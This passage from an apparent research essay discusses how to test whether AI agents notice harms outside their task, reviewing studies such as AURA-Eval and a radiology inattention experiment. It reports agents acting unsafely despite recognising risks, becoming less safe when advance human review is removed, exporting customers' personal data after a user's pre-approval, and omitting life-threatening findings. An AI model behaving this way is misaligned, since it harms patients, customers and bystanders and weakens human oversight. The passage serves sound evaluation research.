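Comparing only the wall and the neighbour would identify the forgetful agent, but the double payment is needed to separate the narrow agent from the indifferent one. An agent that goes beyond its task to save the user money, but not to keep a neighbour out of hospital, is not just sticking to its task. A fourth fact that matters to nobody, such as the colour of the old paint, would also be useful. If the agent mentions the neighbour's illness no more often than the old colour, it is giving the harm no special attention.

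The comparison is only informative if the facts are equally easy to find. Researchers could ask the same model, in a separate run, to list everything notable in the emails, and adjust the emails' wording until it lists each fact equally often. They might have to make the neighbour's illness harder to spot, because training has probably made models likely to pick out words like "hospital". They should also count what the agent does, not only what it mentions, since it might order fume-free paint without mentioning the neighbour.

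Small differences in miss rate would take many runs to detect. For example, distinguishing 4 per cent from 8 per cent with reasonable confidence takes about 550 runs per fact, which would be easy to do with a model.

### Experiments that come close

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) uses 1,000 cases to test whether models still pick out what is morally relevant when the researchers add distracting text, irrelevant details or earlier chat. Its assessment of the models is optimistic. But the test measures whether responses stay similar after the additions, and a model that missed the harm both times would also give similar responses. The test also doesn't compare moral cues with equally faint non-moral ones.

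Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) come closer in *AURA-Eval* by changing one feature of a situation at a time. In one example, a user asks an agent to shut down a computer at midnight, and the computer is running either video-editing software or an intensive-care monitor. They tested 20 models on 1,249 such items and scored separately whether the agent recognised the risk in its written reasoning and whether its next action was safe.

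Most often, when a model acted unsafely, it had missed the risk and carried out the request. Recognising the risk helped, but about half of Llama-3.1-8B's actions were still unsafe even when it spelled out the harmful consequences, so those unsafe actions can't be failures to notice.

The leading models acted unsafely in 5 to 7 per cent of cases where there was a safe way to do what the user asked, and in 27 to 40 per cent of cases where there wasn't. This resembles weak concern, which is enough to avoid harm when the agent can do so and still complete the task. However, a forgetful agent could produce a similar pattern, because it may pick an available safe option by luck without noticing any risk.

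A result about oversight is harder to explain as forgetting. When Shang and colleagues removed the chance for anyone to review an action beforehand, 45 of 86 previously safe responses (52 per cent) became unsafe. Some of these changes may be random, because making an action affect more people or things, which ought to make an agent more careful, also turned 14 of 78 safe responses unsafe. But that is a much smaller share, at 18 per cent.

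In one case, models at first refused to send customers' personal data outside the company without a check. They sent the data once the user had approved the transfer in advance and become unavailable, though it was just as sensitive as before. The models seem to have treated the user's approval as settling the matter, which suggests either deference to the user or too little concern for the customers.

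The experiment closest to the matched-cue test is based on human inattention. In a well-known study, 83 per cent of radiologists who were looking for lung nodules failed to report a gorilla that researchers had added to the scan. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) uses 64 written radiology scenarios, each with a nodule and an unrelated, life-threatening finding, such as trapped air pressing on the heart and lungs. When the prompt asked for all significant findings, four models reported the life-threatening one almost every time. When it asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the other finding in 8 per cent of scenarios, GPT-4o mini in 9 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53 per cent. When the models were told to report only the nodule, none of them ever mentioned the other finding.

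These models could find the danger, but whether they reported it depended on how the task was worded. This suggests that they were focused narrowly on the task, not that they forgot the danger. A second experiment supports the same explanation. The models counted pairs of ribs on chest images to which Shin had added a yellow star or a faint disc. While counting, the two GPT models never mentioned the star and the two Claude models mentioned it about half the time, although all four usually mentioned it when asked to describe everything. Since the models also left out a harmless star, their silence about the dangerous findings need not reflect any special disregard for patients.

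However, one of the seven models Shin tested reliably reported dangers outside its task. Its training had evidently not made it narrow in this way, or had taught it to make an exception for danger.

It is unclear whether the other models missed the danger or noticed it and left it out, because their final reports would look the same either way. A radiologist who overlooked the trapped air while studying the nodule might be forgivable, but one who saw it and said nothing because nobody had asked would be shockingly indifferent to the patient.

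Neither experiment includes an equally faint cue that matters to the task, such as an easily overlooked old scan showing that the nodule has grown. Without one, we can't tell how much of the models' silence comes from simply being unreliable with faint details. Shin's scenarios could quite easily include the old scan, along with a problem outside the task that matters only to the hospital's finances, such as a billing error. If a model reported the growth and the billing error but not the trapped air, a narrow focus on the task would no longer explain its silence.
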